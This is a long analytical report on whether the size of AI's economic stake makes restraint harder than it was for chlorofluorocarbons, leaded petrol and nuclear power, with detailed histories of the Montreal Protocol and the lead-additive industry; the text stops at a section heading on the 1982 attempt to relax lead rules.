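# The economic stake in AI compared with chlorofluorocarbons, leaded petrol and early nuclear power, and what its size means for restraint

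## The claim to be judged and the ways to measure a stake

Governments and companies have restricted profitable technologies before. From the 1970s onwards they phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, took lead out of petrol, and in many countries slowed or stopped the building of nuclear power plants. People who want limits on artificial intelligence (AI) cite these episodes as evidence that limits can work. A common reply is that those industries were small compared with AI.

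In this report, the economic stake in an activity means what owners, workers, lenders, suppliers and customers would lose if a rule restricted it. Restraint means any limit on the activity, binding or voluntary, from a short delay to a permanent ban.

### The claim in three steps

The strongest version of the claim is that past restraint succeeded because the industries were small enough that governments could override them and firms could give them up. On this view, because AI is far larger, restraint on it is much less feasible than the precedents suggest, even if it is not impossible.

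Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the claim more starkly in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that with trillions of dollars a year to be made, AI is "such a glittering prize" that humanity will struggle to restrain it in any way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this the bleakest passage of the essay. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of economic arguments, gives a more academic version, that if AI could raise output by several orders of magnitude, governments would have strong reasons not to restrict it, and everyone else would have strong reasons to get around any restriction. Both versions rest on what AI may earn one day, while accounts of the older industries usually rest on what those industries earned at the time, so the comparison is uneven.

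The claim has three steps, and each needs its own evidence.

The step about size holds that the older stakes were small when governments acted. Forecasts from the period matter most, because politicians respond to the costs they expect. The best support comes from *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argued that the low expected cost of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, dampened public and private resistance. The treaty was expected to cost the United States $21 billion. But hindsight can make old stakes look smaller than they were. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* lists dozens of technologies that states delayed or abandoned, and warns that later observers tend to assume such projects were never viable.

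The step about size now holds that the AI stake is much larger. Testing this requires measuring every industry the same way, in the same prices and relative to the size of the economy at the time. It also requires deciding which kind of restraint is meant. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith distinguishes a company that slows down alone from companies or countries that slow down together. Far less money is at risk if a single laboratory spends a lead of some months on safety work than if a treaty halts development everywhere.

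The effect of size on politics is the hardest to establish, because the older industries also differed from AI in other ways. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Dlal called the ozone problem exceptionally easy and a poor guide to AI because the industry was concentrated, there were few plants and substitution was easy. None of these reasons is about size, and a reply pointed out that only a handful of laboratories build the most advanced AI models. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* similarly cites few producers, few uses and readily available substitutes. The Irish Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty with AI to competition between firms and between the United States and China. That competition could persist in a much smaller industry.

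To isolate the effect of size, we would need cases where a large stake failed to prevent restraint or a small one succeeded. One comparison from the CFC case fits the claim poorly. In the mid-1970s the United States accounted for nearly half of world CFC use, yet it banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, while Britain, with a smaller market, resisted controls for years. This is partly because American shoppers had already cut their aerosol purchases by more than half, so the ban removed a business that was shrinking anyway.

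Sunstein's main explanation for American support likewise rests on benefits as well as cost. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if the United States acted alone, the $21 billion cost would bring benefits of $1,373 billion, mostly from avoided skin cancer. On those figures, the policy would still have paid for itself at sixty times the cost. The stake was therefore small relative to the harm, though not necessarily small in absolute terms.

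### The four industries

CFCs are stable gases that do not burn. Manufacturers adopted them for refrigerators because the alternatives were toxic or flammable, and later put them into air conditioners, foams and above all aerosol cans. DuPont in the United States was the largest producer, and Imperial Chemical Industries led in Britain. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut, and governments later tightened it to a full phase-out. Jehn (2026) notes that DuPont came to support the treaty only after it had found substitutes to sell.

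Oil refiners added lead compounds to petrol to stop engines knocking, a fault in which the fuel ignites at the wrong moment. The Ethyl Corporation, a joint venture of General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, built the American market, and Associated Octel supplied Britain and many other countries. Lead from exhausts damages children's brains, and lead also ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. The United States lowered the limit in steps and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

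Nuclear power plants turn the heat from splitting uranium atoms into electricity. Westinghouse and General Electric sold many early American reactors to power companies. Opponents feared accidents, radiation and long-lived waste. Italy banned nuclear power, but elsewhere restraint more often came through safety rules that made plants slower and more expensive to build. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* dates the American halt in new plants from 1978 to 2023, although reactors already under construction continued to open during that period.

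AI here means large general-purpose models that write, program and carry out long tasks, together with the chips and data centres that run them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build leading models, and Nvidia designs many of the chips. The alleged harms range from misuse and unemployment to systems that escape human control. No government has yet imposed a general limit on building more capable models. But in September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments towards a slowdown, which Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. Eight months earlier, Amodei's essay had called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". The commitments do not yet amount to a slowdown, and *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026), an Irish Times column in favour of one, concedes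 that it will be hard both practically and politically. Still, a large stake evidently did not prevent the firms that hold it from changing their position.

### Five measures of a stake

Annual revenue is what customers pay for the product in a year. It is the easiest figure to find, and trade associations and journalists quote it most. For young companies they often use annualised revenue, which is the latest month or quarter scaled up to a full year. Revenue leaves out what the seller spends to earn it, and it doesn't show how much the product matters to a firm with other lines of business. *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a survey of past bans, emphasises that CFCs brought in only a small part of their makers' revenue, which a total for CFC sales would not show.

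Annual profit is a closer measure of what owners would fight for. Sunstein thinks DuPont found it easier to change sides because CFCs were not especially profitable. But profit leaves out wages and suppliers' income, and it doesn't work for a young industry whose firms deliberately lose money to grow. It is mainly of interest to shareholders and financial analysts, but people who think the older stakes were large use it too. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, for example, cites a German law of 2010 that extended the life of nuclear plants and offered their owners about €73 billion in extra profit. The government then reversed the policy, and some of the firms sued.

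A third way is to count capital in place plus committed spending, meaning the plants, data centres and chips that firms own and the future payments they have already contracted to make. This measures the exposure of lenders, builders and the towns where the assets stand. It is a poor guide to whether the assets will ever earn back their cost, or whether they could be used for something else under a new rule. Utilities, banks and firms seeking compensation tend to quote it.

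Valuation is what investors' prices imply a whole company is worth. It depends mostly on the profits they expect later, so it can halve in a year when sales rise. It also covers everything else the company does, so Google's valuation includes search advertising as well as AI. Investors and the financial press favour this measure. In his essay, Amodei imagines AI and chip companies with revenue of about $3 trillion a year and a valuation of about $30 trillion, which makes the industry ten times larger by valuation than by revenue. The older industries may have no comparable figure. DuPont's CFC business, for example, had no share price of its own.

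The widest measure counts everything that depends on the product, such as the food that refrigerators keep cold or the construction jobs at data centres. It captures dependence but usually overstates the loss, because customers switch to something else and workers find other jobs. Opponents of restraint like it because it gives a large figure. David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI until March 2026, wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy", and put AI at 75% of growth in the first quarter. According to Bove (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, investment in computing equipment, software and research contributed 1.52 percentage points of 2% growth. Without that investment, the economy would still have grown by about 0.5%. Those categories also include much spending unrelated to AI, and the Economic Policy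 Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* adds that nobody has settled how much AI investment goes on imports, which add nothing to American output.

Job counts need the same care because they can include temporary work. Bove cites the American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, which expects data centres to create nearly 700,000 permanent jobs and 4.7 million temporary ones that end when the buildings are finished.

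### One invented firm, measured five ways

Imagine a chemical company, Alpha, with one product and one new plant. The plant cost $1 billion, will last ten years and cannot make anything else. Customers pay Alpha $500 million a year. Wages, materials and energy cost $300 million, which leaves $200 million in cash. Alpha's accountants spread the cost of the plant over ten years, so they deduct $100 million a year and report the remaining $100 million as profit. Ignoring interest, investors who expect ten such years would pay $2 billion for the company. Alpha's customers use the chemical in goods that sell for $5 billion a year.

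| Measure | Alpha's figure | Flow or stock |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $500 million | Flow |
| Annual profit, as reported | $100 million | Flow |
| Capital in place plus committed spending | $1,000 million | Stock |
| Valuation | $2,000 million | Stock |
| Wider activity | $5,000 million | Flow |

A flow is an amount per year, while a stock is an amount at one moment. Comparing Alpha's valuation, a stock, with the revenue of an identical firm, a flow, makes Alpha look four times larger. Adding Alpha's stocks together is also a mistake. It counts the plant twice, because investors pay $2,000 million for what the $1,000 million plant will earn.

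The same confusion can arise with real estimates. Sunstein's $21 billion for the Montreal Protocol is a total over many years. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) priced a CFC phase-out at about $2 billion a year for the United States. The two estimates differ in scope and price year, but a reader who missed the words "a year" would think one source had found a stake ten times smaller. Josh Bivens, also of the Economic Policy Institute, shows how to turn a stock into a flow. By the standard estimate, Americans spend about two cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so a $10 trillion fall in share prices would lower their spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of national output.

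Now suppose a government bans Alpha's product. Alpha has already spent the $1,000 million either way, which economists call a sunk cost. The ban destroys the $2,000 million that Alpha still expected to earn, and the plant becomes a stranded asset, meaning one that has lost its value because a rule stopped its use. If demand had already collapsed and the plant brought in only $20 million a year, the same ban would cost Alpha $200 million, although the plant had cost just as much to build. Committed spending falls between sunk costs and expected earnings. If Alpha had signed a $400 million contract for a second plant with a right to cancel for $50 million, the ban would cost it the $50 million cancellation fee plus whatever profit it expected from the second plant.

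Alpha's loss is still not society's loss. Suppose a rival, Beta, has spare capacity and makes a substitute at a cost of $410 million a year, which customers buy for $530 million. Alpha loses $200 million a year, customers pay $30 million more, and Beta gains $120 million. The net loss is $110 million a year, a little over half of Alpha's. If the banned product had been doing $150 million of damage a year, the ban leaves society $40 million a year better off, but Alpha still has just as much reason to fight it. If Alpha owned Beta, its loss would shrink to $80 million a year.

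A technology's private value can be far smaller than its social value. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the research group AI Impacts examined nuclear power, deliberate cooling of the climate and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. People held back from these even though the value at stake ran from hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. AI Impacts counts this as only qualified evidence against the claim about size, because much of the value would have gone to the public, and any one actor might have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. It expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create, which favours the claim.

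Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, makes the opposite correction to the social stake, because the resources that now go into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. If an electrician wires houses instead of data centres, the country loses only the difference in value between the two jobs, while the owner of the data centre loses the whole return on it.

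## Counting the chlorofluorocarbon stake

CFCs were cheap gases used in expensive machines, so estimates of the stake range from about $1 billion to more than $100 billion, depending on whether they cover the gases, the businesses that used them or the machines that ran on them. The estimates also mix American with worldwide figures, and yearly flows with stocks.

### Sales of the chemical

In *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) call CFCs a "billion-dollar-a-year product". They also use "multibillion dollar product" in a heading, so the first phrase is best read as an order of magnitude. In March 1988 the Los Angeles Times gave a more exact figure of $2.7 billion a year (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*), but did not say whether this was the American market or the world's.

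The $2.7 billion is almost certainly a world figure. Industry estimates that a British minister gave Parliament in December 1987 put output in 1986 at 440,000 tonnes in the European Community, 300,000 in the United States and 290,000 in the rest of the world, or 1.03 million tonnes altogether (Hansard 1987). The $2.7 billion comes to about $2.60 a kilogram if spread over world output, but $9 if spread over American output alone. The higher price is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's remark that CFCs were so inexpensive that mechanics routinely let leftover gas escape when they recharged a car's air conditioning. Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's CFC division, also spoke of "$3 billion of CFCs sold worldwide", according to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper critical of the company. If American prices were close to the world average, American factories sold about $800 million worth a year.

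DuPont supplied about a quarter of the world's CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. That share implies sales of roughly $700 million a year, a little over 2% of the company's revenue of about $30 billion in the late 1980s. CFCs' share of profit is harder to estimate. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, had not been highly profitable since the late 1970s. CFC-113, which electronics firms used to clean circuit boards, earned better margins.

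### Goods, jobs and equipment

In 1975, when Congress and a dozen states were considering limits on CFCs, a DuPont spokesman estimated that industry directly connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. Consumer prices slightly more than doubled between 1975 and 1988, so the $8 billion is worth nearly $18 billion in 1988 money. That is more than twenty times the value of the CFCs that American factories sold.

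The spokesman was counting business that used CFCs, and most of that business could continue without them. The first evidence came from aerosols, which took more than half of the CFCs used in the United States in the early 1970s. The restrictions of 1978 cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95%, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) noted in the Federal Register (1987). Manufacturers had begun switching to other propellants before the restrictions took effect, and they continued to sell aerosols.

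Industry groups kept counting this way. In *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, McDonald (1989), drawing on Kevin Fay, the director of the main industry lobby, wrote that billions of dollars' worth of products and perhaps hundreds of thousands of American jobs depended on CFCs. In *Fluorocarbon Industry Contributes $158 Billion To U.S. Economy* (2013), the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, an industry coalition, counted sales of later fluorocarbons and of the products that contain them. Such a total includes the full price of an air conditioner, although the gas inside costs a small fraction of that.

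The stock of equipment is larger than any of these except the 2013 total. In *The High Cost of Cool*, a 1994 paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank critical of the phase-out, Lieberman valued the American air-conditioning and refrigeration equipment that ran on CFCs at more than $100 billion.

| What the figure counts | Amount | Place and period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC sales | $2.7 billion a year | World, 1988 | Los Angeles Times |
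| CFC sales | About $0.8 billion a year | United States, late 1980s | World sales times the American share of output |
| DuPont's CFC sales | About $0.7 billion a year | World, late 1980s | World sales times DuPont's share |
| Business connected with CFCs | Over $8 billion a year | United States, 1975 | DuPont's spokesman |
| Cooling equipment using CFCs | Over $100 billion, a stock | United States, early 1990s | Lieberman |

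The CFC stake included the equipment that used the gas, but people who think the stake was trivial usually count only sales of the gas. The National Academies expected the switch away from CFCs to add $60 to the price of each replacement for America's 80 million household refrigerators, or $4.8 billion in all. Each refrigerator contained about a kilogram of CFCs, so at $2.60 a kilogram the gas in all 80 million was worth about $210 million, less than a twentieth of the extra amount owners were expected to pay.

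The Montreal Protocol limited the production of new CFCs and left existing machines running, so counting the full value of the equipment as a loss is the opposite mistake. Owners stood to lose the cost of more expensive refills, conversion or early replacement, which was much less than the machines were worth. The size of the loss depended on the timetable. American factories made 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers in 1987, about a tenth of the number of refrigerators in American homes. Over a decade or so, most households would have bought a new one anyway, and the $4.8 billion would come to less than $500 million a year. A sudden ban would have put far more of the $100 billion at risk.

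The firms that used CFCs understood this, and many of them argued about how quickly to phase them out. The Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association told the Los Angeles Times that carmakers could tolerate an "orderly" phase-out, but a quick one might cause problems for owners of older cars. Appliance makers were also worried because Congress had just required more efficient refrigerators, and they had planned to meet the requirement with better CFC-based insulation.

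### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It opposed restrictions in 1975, but in September 1986 it announced its support for an international limit. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the change to a decade of commercial trouble followed by the prospect of new rules.

In 1975 the consumer-goods company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other large companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The federal ban then removed most of the remaining aerosol market, leaving American producers with more plant than they could use, while European firms went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and its American competitors lost about 20% of the global market. The spare capacity kept American producers from raising prices,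 which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont cut its manufacturing costs and gave large customers discounts, but its CFC business did not recover its former profitability.

DuPont had no better product to replace CFCs. Its chemists had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" while CFCs remained available, so only a restriction on CFCs could create a market for them. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimates of future ozone loss, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

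By 1986 a restriction looked likely. The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to control any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer, without first proving that it did. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued to make the agency use this power, and the settlement required the EPA to propose rules by December 1987 or explain why it would not. Joe Steed, environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, and Fay came to believe that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. American rules alone would have repeated the experience of the 1970s, when DuPont lost customers that its European competitors kept, whereas a treaty would bind the Europeans too.

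The treaty was even more attractive because DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12. At those prices, a producer could lose four-fifths to nine-tenths of its volume and still take in the same revenue. Revenue overstates the gain, since the substitutes would cost more to make. But they also needed sophisticated engineering and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep smaller competitors out. Refrigerator makers could absorb the increase because the gas was a small part of their costs. Glas expected regulation to eliminate 70% of the $3 billion world market and saw this as "a tremendous market potential".

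Even CFCs themselves stood to become more valuable for a while. The EPA planned to give production quotas to the firms that had made CFCs in 1986, and the Federal Trade Commission's staff noted that domestic producers would receive all American production permits. As supply shrank, prices would rise and quota holders would collect the difference. In its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), the EPA estimated that these transfers from customers would be worth between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion by 2000, or roughly two to nine years of American CFC sales. The agency worried that producers might delay substitutes to keep collecting this money, and considered charging a fee or auctioning the quotas. Congress later captured part of the gain with a tax.

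Many participants gave other explanations. Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme, welcomed "a new era of environmental statesmanship". DuPont's managers attributed their decisions to the scientific evidence, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week in March 1988 when the company decided to stop making CFCs. *DuPont's Choice* (2026), an INSEAD business-school case, credits a combination of science, innovation and cooperation between industry and government. Maxwell and Briscoe consider political pressure, scientific knowledge and commercial incentives all necessary.

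CFC prices had been weak and plants idle since the late 1970s, and DuPont had shelved its substitutes under those same conditions. Then, in 1985, scientists reported the ozone hole, a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. They had not yet shown that CFCs caused it, and the measurements then available showed no significant fall in total ozone worldwide, but the hole alarmed the public and revived the threat of regulation. DuPont's own scientists also calculated in 1986 that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. So the poor state of the business explains why DuPont could change sides cheaply, but the hole and the threat of regulation better explain why it did so in 1986.

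Scientific evidence had a more direct effect two years later. On 4 March 1988 Heckert wrote to senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere by more than models had predicted. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. By then the company had spent two years moving towards substitutes, which made a quick response much easier to afford.

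### The treaty and the dispute over speed

The Montreal Protocol set out a phase-down, a limit tightened in steps on a published timetable. It froze production and consumption of CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989, then lowered the limit to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. For halons, related chemicals used to fight fires, the protocol required only a freeze from 1992. The limits applied to a total that weighted each chemical by how much ozone it could destroy. CFC-113 had a weight of 0.8 against 1.0 for CFC-11, so a country that gave up 80 tonnes of CFC-11 could make another 100 tonnes of CFC-113, which let producers keep their most valuable products longest.

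The same percentage cut put less at stake in Europe than in the United States. According to McDonald's figures, aerosols still accounted for just over half of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that European countries used in 1987. Europe could meet most of its target by replacing CFCs in aerosols, for which cheap alternatives already existed. American companies had stopped using CFCs in aerosols a decade earlier, so they had to make their cuts in refrigeration, foam and solvents.

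DuPont supported the treaty but resisted a faster timetable. The EPA and environmental groups wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont's officials preferred 20 to 30 years. The officials accepted the 50% cut partly because they expected domestic rules to be stricter. European producers were more reluctant and initially wanted a ceiling high enough to allow some growth. In January 1990 DuPont testified that bringing the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a collection of industry warnings assembled by critics. Less than two years later, the company adopted 1996 as its own deadline (Los Angeles Times, 1991). By then there were new findings of ozone loss, but DuPont had also committed itself to substitutes that would sell better once CFCs were gone. Its executives encouraged the EPA to speed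 up, and President George H. W. Bush brought the deadline for ending American production forward to the end of 1995.

The treaty also protected firms in member countries from competitors outside it. From 1990 members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them too. Members also agreed to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and to stop importing them from non-members. They were to consider extending the ban to goods made with CFCs, which could have included televisions and computers. A country that stayed out to keep its industry's costs low therefore risked losing its export markets.

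Poorer countries had a different stake, since they used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators. The treaty allowed developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms a person to delay compliance by up to ten years. China and India still held back, and McDonald thought one reason was uncertainty about how much help they would get. In London in June 1990, richer countries agreed to set up a fund to help pay for the transition, and governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Developing countries also wanted access to the new technology, which governments promised to make easier. But they rejected compulsory licensing, so DuPont and other large producers kept control of the substitutes from which they hoped to profit.

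### Forecast and actual costs

American officials expected the benefits of cutting chlorofluorocarbons to be far larger than the costs. In a May 1987 memo, the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would save nearly a million American lives, which it valued at about $1.3 trillion. It valued the lives that a further 30% cut would save at another $106 billion (National Security Archive, 1987). Five days later, *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a paper for the Reagan White House's Domestic Policy Council, drew on EPA estimates to warn that the costs of inaction were "potentially enormous".

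The $21 billion cost that Sunstein cites comes from the EPA's final analysis of August 1988. It covers the United States through 2075, in 1985 dollars, with later costs discounted at 2% a year. Spread evenly over those years at the same discount rate, it comes to about $500 million a year. The EPA put the benefits to the United States at $3,575 billion, about 170 times the cost, assuming all the expected members took part. It valued each avoided death from skin cancer at $3 million.

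The estimates of both costs and benefits were imprecise. The benefits arrive late, so a higher discount rate shrinks them sharply. Even at 6%, though, avoided cancer deaths were worth about 12 times the cost. The $21 billion cost estimate assumed that industries would adopt alternatives promptly. For a slightly stricter plan, with an eventual American cut of 80%, the EPA's estimates ran from $24 billion to $65 billion, depending on how fast firms adapted. The agency left out temporary layoffs and administrative costs, as well as some benefits, such as less pain and suffering from skin cancer.

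The speed of industry's response affected costs most in the first years. The EPA expected costs of $2.9 billion by 2000 if most industries responded slowly. It expected quick action by just five groups of firms, including solvent users, hospitals and the makers and repairers of car air conditioners, to reduce this to $1.1 billion.

Some users gave up CFCs faster than DuPont had planned. Electronics firms switched from CFC-113 to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for a substitute chemical. This removed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Demand for CFC-11 and CFC-12 also fell more quickly than the company expected. Substitutes were expensive, but this caused little trouble because they were still a small part of the cost of the finished product. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of former CFC demand with HCFCs, which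 do less damage to ozone, but in 1990 Congress limited these too and set a date for eventually banning the most widely used one.

Lieberman's estimate was far less favourable for consumers. He forecast that the phase-out would cost the United States between $44.5 billion and $99.4 billion over a decade, and suggested it might be the most expensive environmental measure yet taken. His figures differ from the EPA's early estimates partly because the rules had changed. The EPA had costed a 50% cut by 1998, while Lieberman was writing about a complete end to production by 1996. Even so, his upper figure is close to his own estimate of the value of all the cooling equipment that used CFCs.

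The slow replacement of chillers, the large air-conditioning units used in buildings, makes that upper figure look doubtful. By 2000 owners had converted or replaced 45% of them, according to the EPA's *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*, so more than half still ran on CFCs four years after American production had ended. Recycling helped to make this possible, and The Christian Science Monitor reported that DuPont sold reclaimed CFCs at the same price as new. The new chillers were also more efficient and saved their owners $480 million a year in electricity. Some of those owners would have bought better machines anyway, so the phase-out caused only part of that saving.

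## Counting the leaded-petrol stake

In the late 1970s American companies sold at least $550 million of lead additives a year. Adjusted for inflation, that is a little more than American CFC sales a decade later. But the figure covers only the chemical companies that made the additives. Oil refiners had a separate stake, because lead was the cheapest way to raise octane, a measure of how well a fuel resists knocking. Car makers had benefited from high-octane fuel since the 1920s, but by the mid-1970s they needed petrol without lead.

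### The additive makers

Four companies supplied the whole American market. Barnes (1981) set out their sales while judging the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against them, *In the Matter of Ethyl Corporation, et al*.

| Company | Lead additive sales, 1977 | All sales, 1977 | Lead's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethyl | Over $200 million | Over $1.2 billion | About 17% |
| DuPont | Over $200 million | Over $9.4 billion | About 2% |
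| PPG | Over $75 million | Over $2.5 billion | About 3% |
| Nalco | Over $75 million | Over $445 million | About 17% |

Lead was about as small a part of DuPont's business as CFCs were. It mattered far more to Ethyl, although less each year. Lead brought in 60% of Ethyl's sales in 1962, according to Reference for Business, a collection of company histories. Ethyl Corporation (1973) told its shareholders that lead's share in 1972 was 34% of $632 million in sales, or about $215 million. The company had bought plastics, paper and aluminium businesses in the meantime.

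Ethyl said only that lead's share of its profit was "substantially higher" than 34%, but its accounts allow an estimate. Its chemicals, including lead, earned 29 cents of operating profit per dollar of sales, compared with 9 cents for its other products. If lead earned the average margin for chemicals, it brought in about $62 million, or half of Ethyl's operating profit. By the 1980s, lead provided only a tenth of profits, according to Reference for Business.

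Estimates for 1985 are rougher. Barnes cites a projection that American demand would fall to 300 million pounds of additive in 1981 and might then level off. At the 1978 list price of about 74 cents a pound, that would be worth $220 million a year. DuPont was more pessimistic and expected motorists to buy only about 26 billion gallons of leaded petrol in 1985. At the legal limit of 1.1 grams of lead a gallon, refiners would have needed about $120 million of additive at the 1978 price. If prices kept up with inflation after 1978, sales in 1985 were between about $200 million and $370 million.

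The business was unusually profitable for its size. In *Opinion of the Commission*, Pertschuk (1983) found that Ethyl and DuPont earned more than one and a half times the normal return for manufacturers, or for chemical companies, every year from 1974 to 1979. An Ethyl executive called the business a "golden goose". An appeals court later overturned the Commission's ruling that the companies' pricing practices were unlawful, but agreed that their profits were high.

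Refiners had no equally cheap alternative, so they kept buying when prices rose. Ethyl calculated that a 10% price increase would reduce its sales volume by only 4%, so its revenue would rise. The companies could therefore raise prices to make up part of the revenue they lost as the market shrank.

A limit on lead would cost the makers years of future profit, but they had little new capital at risk. DuPont estimated that a newly built additive plant would return between 2% and 6% a year. Barnes doubted the estimate, partly because it assumed an older and more expensive process than the one DuPont used, but no company was building such plants. PPG had stopped paying for modernisation around 1973, and the high returns came from equipment that the companies had largely written off. About 80% of production costs, mainly raw materials, disappeared when production stopped.

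### Refiners and car makers

Refiners could replace lead by processing their petrol further, mostly in units called catalytic reformers, but this used more crude oil per gallon. The EPA later estimated that cutting lead to 0.1 gram a gallon would cost refiners $608 million in 1986, which was probably more than the additive makers' entire American revenue. However, this was only about 0.6 cents a gallon across all the petrol sold in the country. Since every refiner faced the same limit, most could expect to pass the cost on to motorists, though small refiners with little reforming equipment were at greater risk.

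The car makers were much larger than the additive makers. General Motors alone had sales of about $30 billion in 1972, nearly fifty times Ethyl's. General Motors' stake in the lead question was its ability to legally sell new models once stricter exhaust standards took effect.

### From the 1920s to the catalytic converter

These interests were aligned at first, because the car maker General Motors, the refiner Standard Oil of New Jersey and the chemical company DuPont all profited from lead. General Motors and Standard Oil formed Ethyl in 1924, when DuPont controlled General Motors and manufactured the additive.

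In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey. New York and several other places banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales while the US Surgeon General held a conference on the danger. An expert committee reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban but wanted research to continue. Sales resumed, and industry-funded scientists did most of the research for the next four decades.

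Leaded petrol had then been on sale for only about three years, so a ban would have cost less than at any later time. The failure to ban it counts against the view that a small stake makes restraint easy. The firms had influence well beyond their additive sales, and they were offering a cheap way to build more powerful engines. Factory workers had plainly been poisoned, but nobody had shown that exhaust fumes hurt the public. The industry's control of later research helped to keep that evidence weak, so the fifty years before the first federal limits were due partly to the industry's power and partly to real ignorance.

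In 1962 General Motors and Standard Oil sold Ethyl to Albemarle, a much smaller paper company, for $200 million. That price is the closest thing to a market valuation of a lead business, and it was about equal to Ethyl's annual lead sales a decade later. The sale also left General Motors with no reason to protect the additive.

In the mid-1960s the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that industrial lead was contaminating people and the environment on a large scale. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut exhaust pollution sharply. Ethyl proposed a device that would work with leaded petrol, but General Motors chose the catalytic converter, in which exhaust gases react on a coating of precious metals. Lead covers the coating and stops the reaction. From July 1974 the EPA made refiners sell at least one unleaded grade, which most new cars needed from the 1975 model year.

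Car makers gained a practical way to meet the standards, and suppliers of converters gained a large new market. Refiners had to handle another grade of fuel. The additive makers lost the most, because their market would shrink as old cars were scrapped. DuPont expected sales of leaded petrol to fall from about 48 billion gallons in 1981 to 15 billion in 1990. Ethyl's share price fell steeply, but its earnings did not, since the change was gradual and the company had other businesses and customers abroad.

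### The limits of 1973 and the court case

Cars with converters needed unleaded petrol, but converters did not require refiners to reduce the lead in petrol for older cars. In late 1973 the EPA ordered that reduction on health grounds. Refiners had to lower the average lead content of all their petrol in five steps, from a recent level of about 2.25 grams a gallon to 0.5 grams by January 1979.

Ethyl had already told its shareholders that it expected motorists would have to accept unleaded petrol. It fought the health limits much harder, arguing that lead from exhausts posed no health hazard and that removing it would damage the economy. Additive makers and refiners sued, and in December 1974 a panel of three federal judges set the limits aside. The full court reversed that decision in March 1976, in *Ethyl Corporation v. EPA*, holding that the agency could act against a significant risk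 without first proving that lead from petrol had harmed people. In 1977 Congress put a similar standard into the Clean Air Act, and the EPA later applied that standard to CFCs.

The companies lost the case but gained time, because the EPA suspended its limits during the lawsuit and afterwards adopted a later schedule. It then excused refiners that together had more than three-quarters of the country's capacity from an interim limit of 0.8 grams. In 1979, fearing petrol shortages, it postponed the final step again. The 0.5-gram limit took effect in October 1980, 21 months late, and small refiners could still use up to 2.65 grams.

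The limit applied to the average lead content of leaded and unleaded petrol, a flaw that helped the additive makers because a refiner that sold more unleaded could put more lead into each leaded gallon. Even so, refiners bought about 24% less additive by volume in 1979 than in 1976, before the strictest limit applied. Much of that fall must have come from new cars with converters.

### The attempt to relax the rules in 1982

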